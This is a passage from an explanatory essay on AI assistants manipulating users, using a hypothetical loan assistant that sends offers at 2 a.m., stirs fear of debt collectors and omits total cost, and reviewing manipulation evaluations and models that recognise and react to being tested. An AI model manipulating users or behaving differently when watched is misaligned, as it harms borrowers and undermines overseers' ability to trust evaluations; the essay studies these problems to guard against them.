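A correction may also have side effects, as happened when Holmov and colleagues edited small models' guesses about their users. A borrower who corrected the assistant's estimate of their income might unknowingly change its estimate of their education.

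A dashboard shows only what its designers thought to look for. They can train a probe for age because they can collect conversations with people whose age they know. It would be harder to find reliable examples of people who make hasty decisions after a bad night, although inferring that about a user would help a dishonest lender far more than inferring their age.

Users also can't tell from a guess how the assistant will use it. The assistant could use "prefers dollars to percentages" to write a clear explanation or an offer that mentions only the monthly payment. The display would be more useful if it gave the reason for each choice, such as "we put the monthly payment first because you are likely to care about it most". Developers would then need to make sure the stated reason was the real one.

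Some influence doesn't depend on a user model. Even a perfect display of how Anthropic's agent modeled the analysts it worked with would not have revealed the coin flips behind its advice.

### What the borrower would gain from each remedy

The lender's assistant could use its user model in five ways, and only the first was clearly good for the borrower. The table shows how four of the remedies would affect those uses. It assumes that the path-specific reward protects the borrower from fear and tiredness, and that its default is an offer sent during the day.

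| Use of the user model | Limited memory | Path-specific reward | Accuracy rule | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the loan in dollars | Borrower may have to ask again | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Putting the monthly payment first | Still possible | Still possible | Still possible | Visible only if it gives reasons |
| Leaving out the total cost | Still possible | Still possible | Blocked only if the rule covers omissions | Still possible |
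| Sending the offer at 2 a.m. | Harder, without a record of sleepless nights | No longer pays | Still possible | Visible only if it gives reasons |
| Stirring fear of debt collectors | Less precise | No longer pays | Blocked if exaggerated | Borrower may notice |

Of the remedies, the path-specific reward works best against the 2 a.m. offer, which is hard to classify under several definitions of manipulation. It is also the furthest from practical use. The lender could get much of the same benefit by sending offers only during the day.

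No remedy in the table reliably stops the assistant from leaving out the total cost, although this is the easiest problem to fix. The lender could automatically add the total to every offer. Rules like this work when developers can say in advance which fact matters most, as with a loan, but they help less with questions such as whether to leave a job.

The lender could also reward the assistant for how borrowers fare over the next few years instead of for getting signatures. This would remove the main reason for all the harmful uses. But the results would arrive slowly, and the assistant might learn to turn away people who were likely to struggle. A lender that profits from expensive loans also has little reason to make the change voluntarily. Article 5 of the EU AI Act might force it to stop the worst practices, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

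### How developers test for manipulation

AI companies disagree about whether to treat manipulation as a severe risk with its own threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets such a threshold, which the company calls exploratory. A model reaches it if the model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The framework classes manipulation as misuse, so it mainly concerns people who use a model to manipulate others. It fits less well when an assistant learns from its users' ratings to manipulate them.

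Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that the first model Google tested this way was more effective than material made without AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. It also didn't reach the lower, early-warning level.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes the method and reports results for Gemini 3 Pro from nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the American version of the finance study, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. Some then talked with an AI that had a hidden goal of promoting one fund, while others read cards that favoured one fund. Everyone divided the money again and could then stake a $1 bonus on their choice.

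Half of the AI conversations used a version told to manipulate, and the other half used a version that had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. In the finance study, both versions were better than the cards at getting people to switch funds and to stake their bonus, and the instruction to manipulate made no significant difference to either result. The instruction did make the AI better at strengthening the views of people who already leaned toward its position.

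The researchers also counted eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency, in the conversations about public policy. The AI used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the hidden goal. Again, telling it to manipulate did not make it significantly more persuasive. Counting tactics in transcripts is therefore a poor way to measure influence, and banning the tactics would leave much of an assistant's influence intact. Some of that influence may be harmless, because the study's measure of success also includes people who were convinced by good arguments.

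Results in one setting may not apply to another. The AI was least effective on health, where the version without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. King (2026) adds in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

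OpenAI took the opposite course in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The company said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. This makes some sense, because the harm from a persuasive model depends heavily on who uses it and how many people it reaches. But it also means no level of persuasive ability would by itself trigger extra safeguards under the framework.

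Anthropic's two thresholds both concern influence campaigns. A model reaches the first if it can automate more than half of the practical steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. To reach the second, it must be able to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and to build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

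To test this, Anthropic has a model run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media, where it must deal with obstacles such as account bans. The company uses a version with less safety training to find out what the model could do without it. Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 out of 32 at discouraging people from voting and 28.5 at inflaming social divisions, compared with 23.5 and 26 for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, puts that model slightly below Mythos 5.1.

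The scores for Mythos 5.1 fall in the range that Anthropic associates with the second threshold, but the company calls the result inconclusive. The scores are close to the maximum, so the test can no longer distinguish between very capable models. Claude simulated the targets, so the test also can't measure whether a real person would come to trust the model or keep a new belief. Anthropic is developing a more realistic test. The fully trained model refused to run either campaign.

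xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities it assesses. None of these capability thresholds would tell the borrower much about an ordinary loan assistant, which could mislead people about money without being able to run a political campaign.

Tests of how a model chooses to behave face a further problem if the model can tell it is being tested. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic said little about how this changed the model's behaviour, so it is unclear whether the audits made the model look better or worse than it is.

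Training a system to understand people could make this problem worse, since recognising a tester partly involves working out what someone wants. An auditor could avoid the problem by examining the offers that a lender's real customers received. If the most anxious borrowers kept getting offers in the middle of the night, that would suggest manipulation even if the assistant had behaved well in a test.
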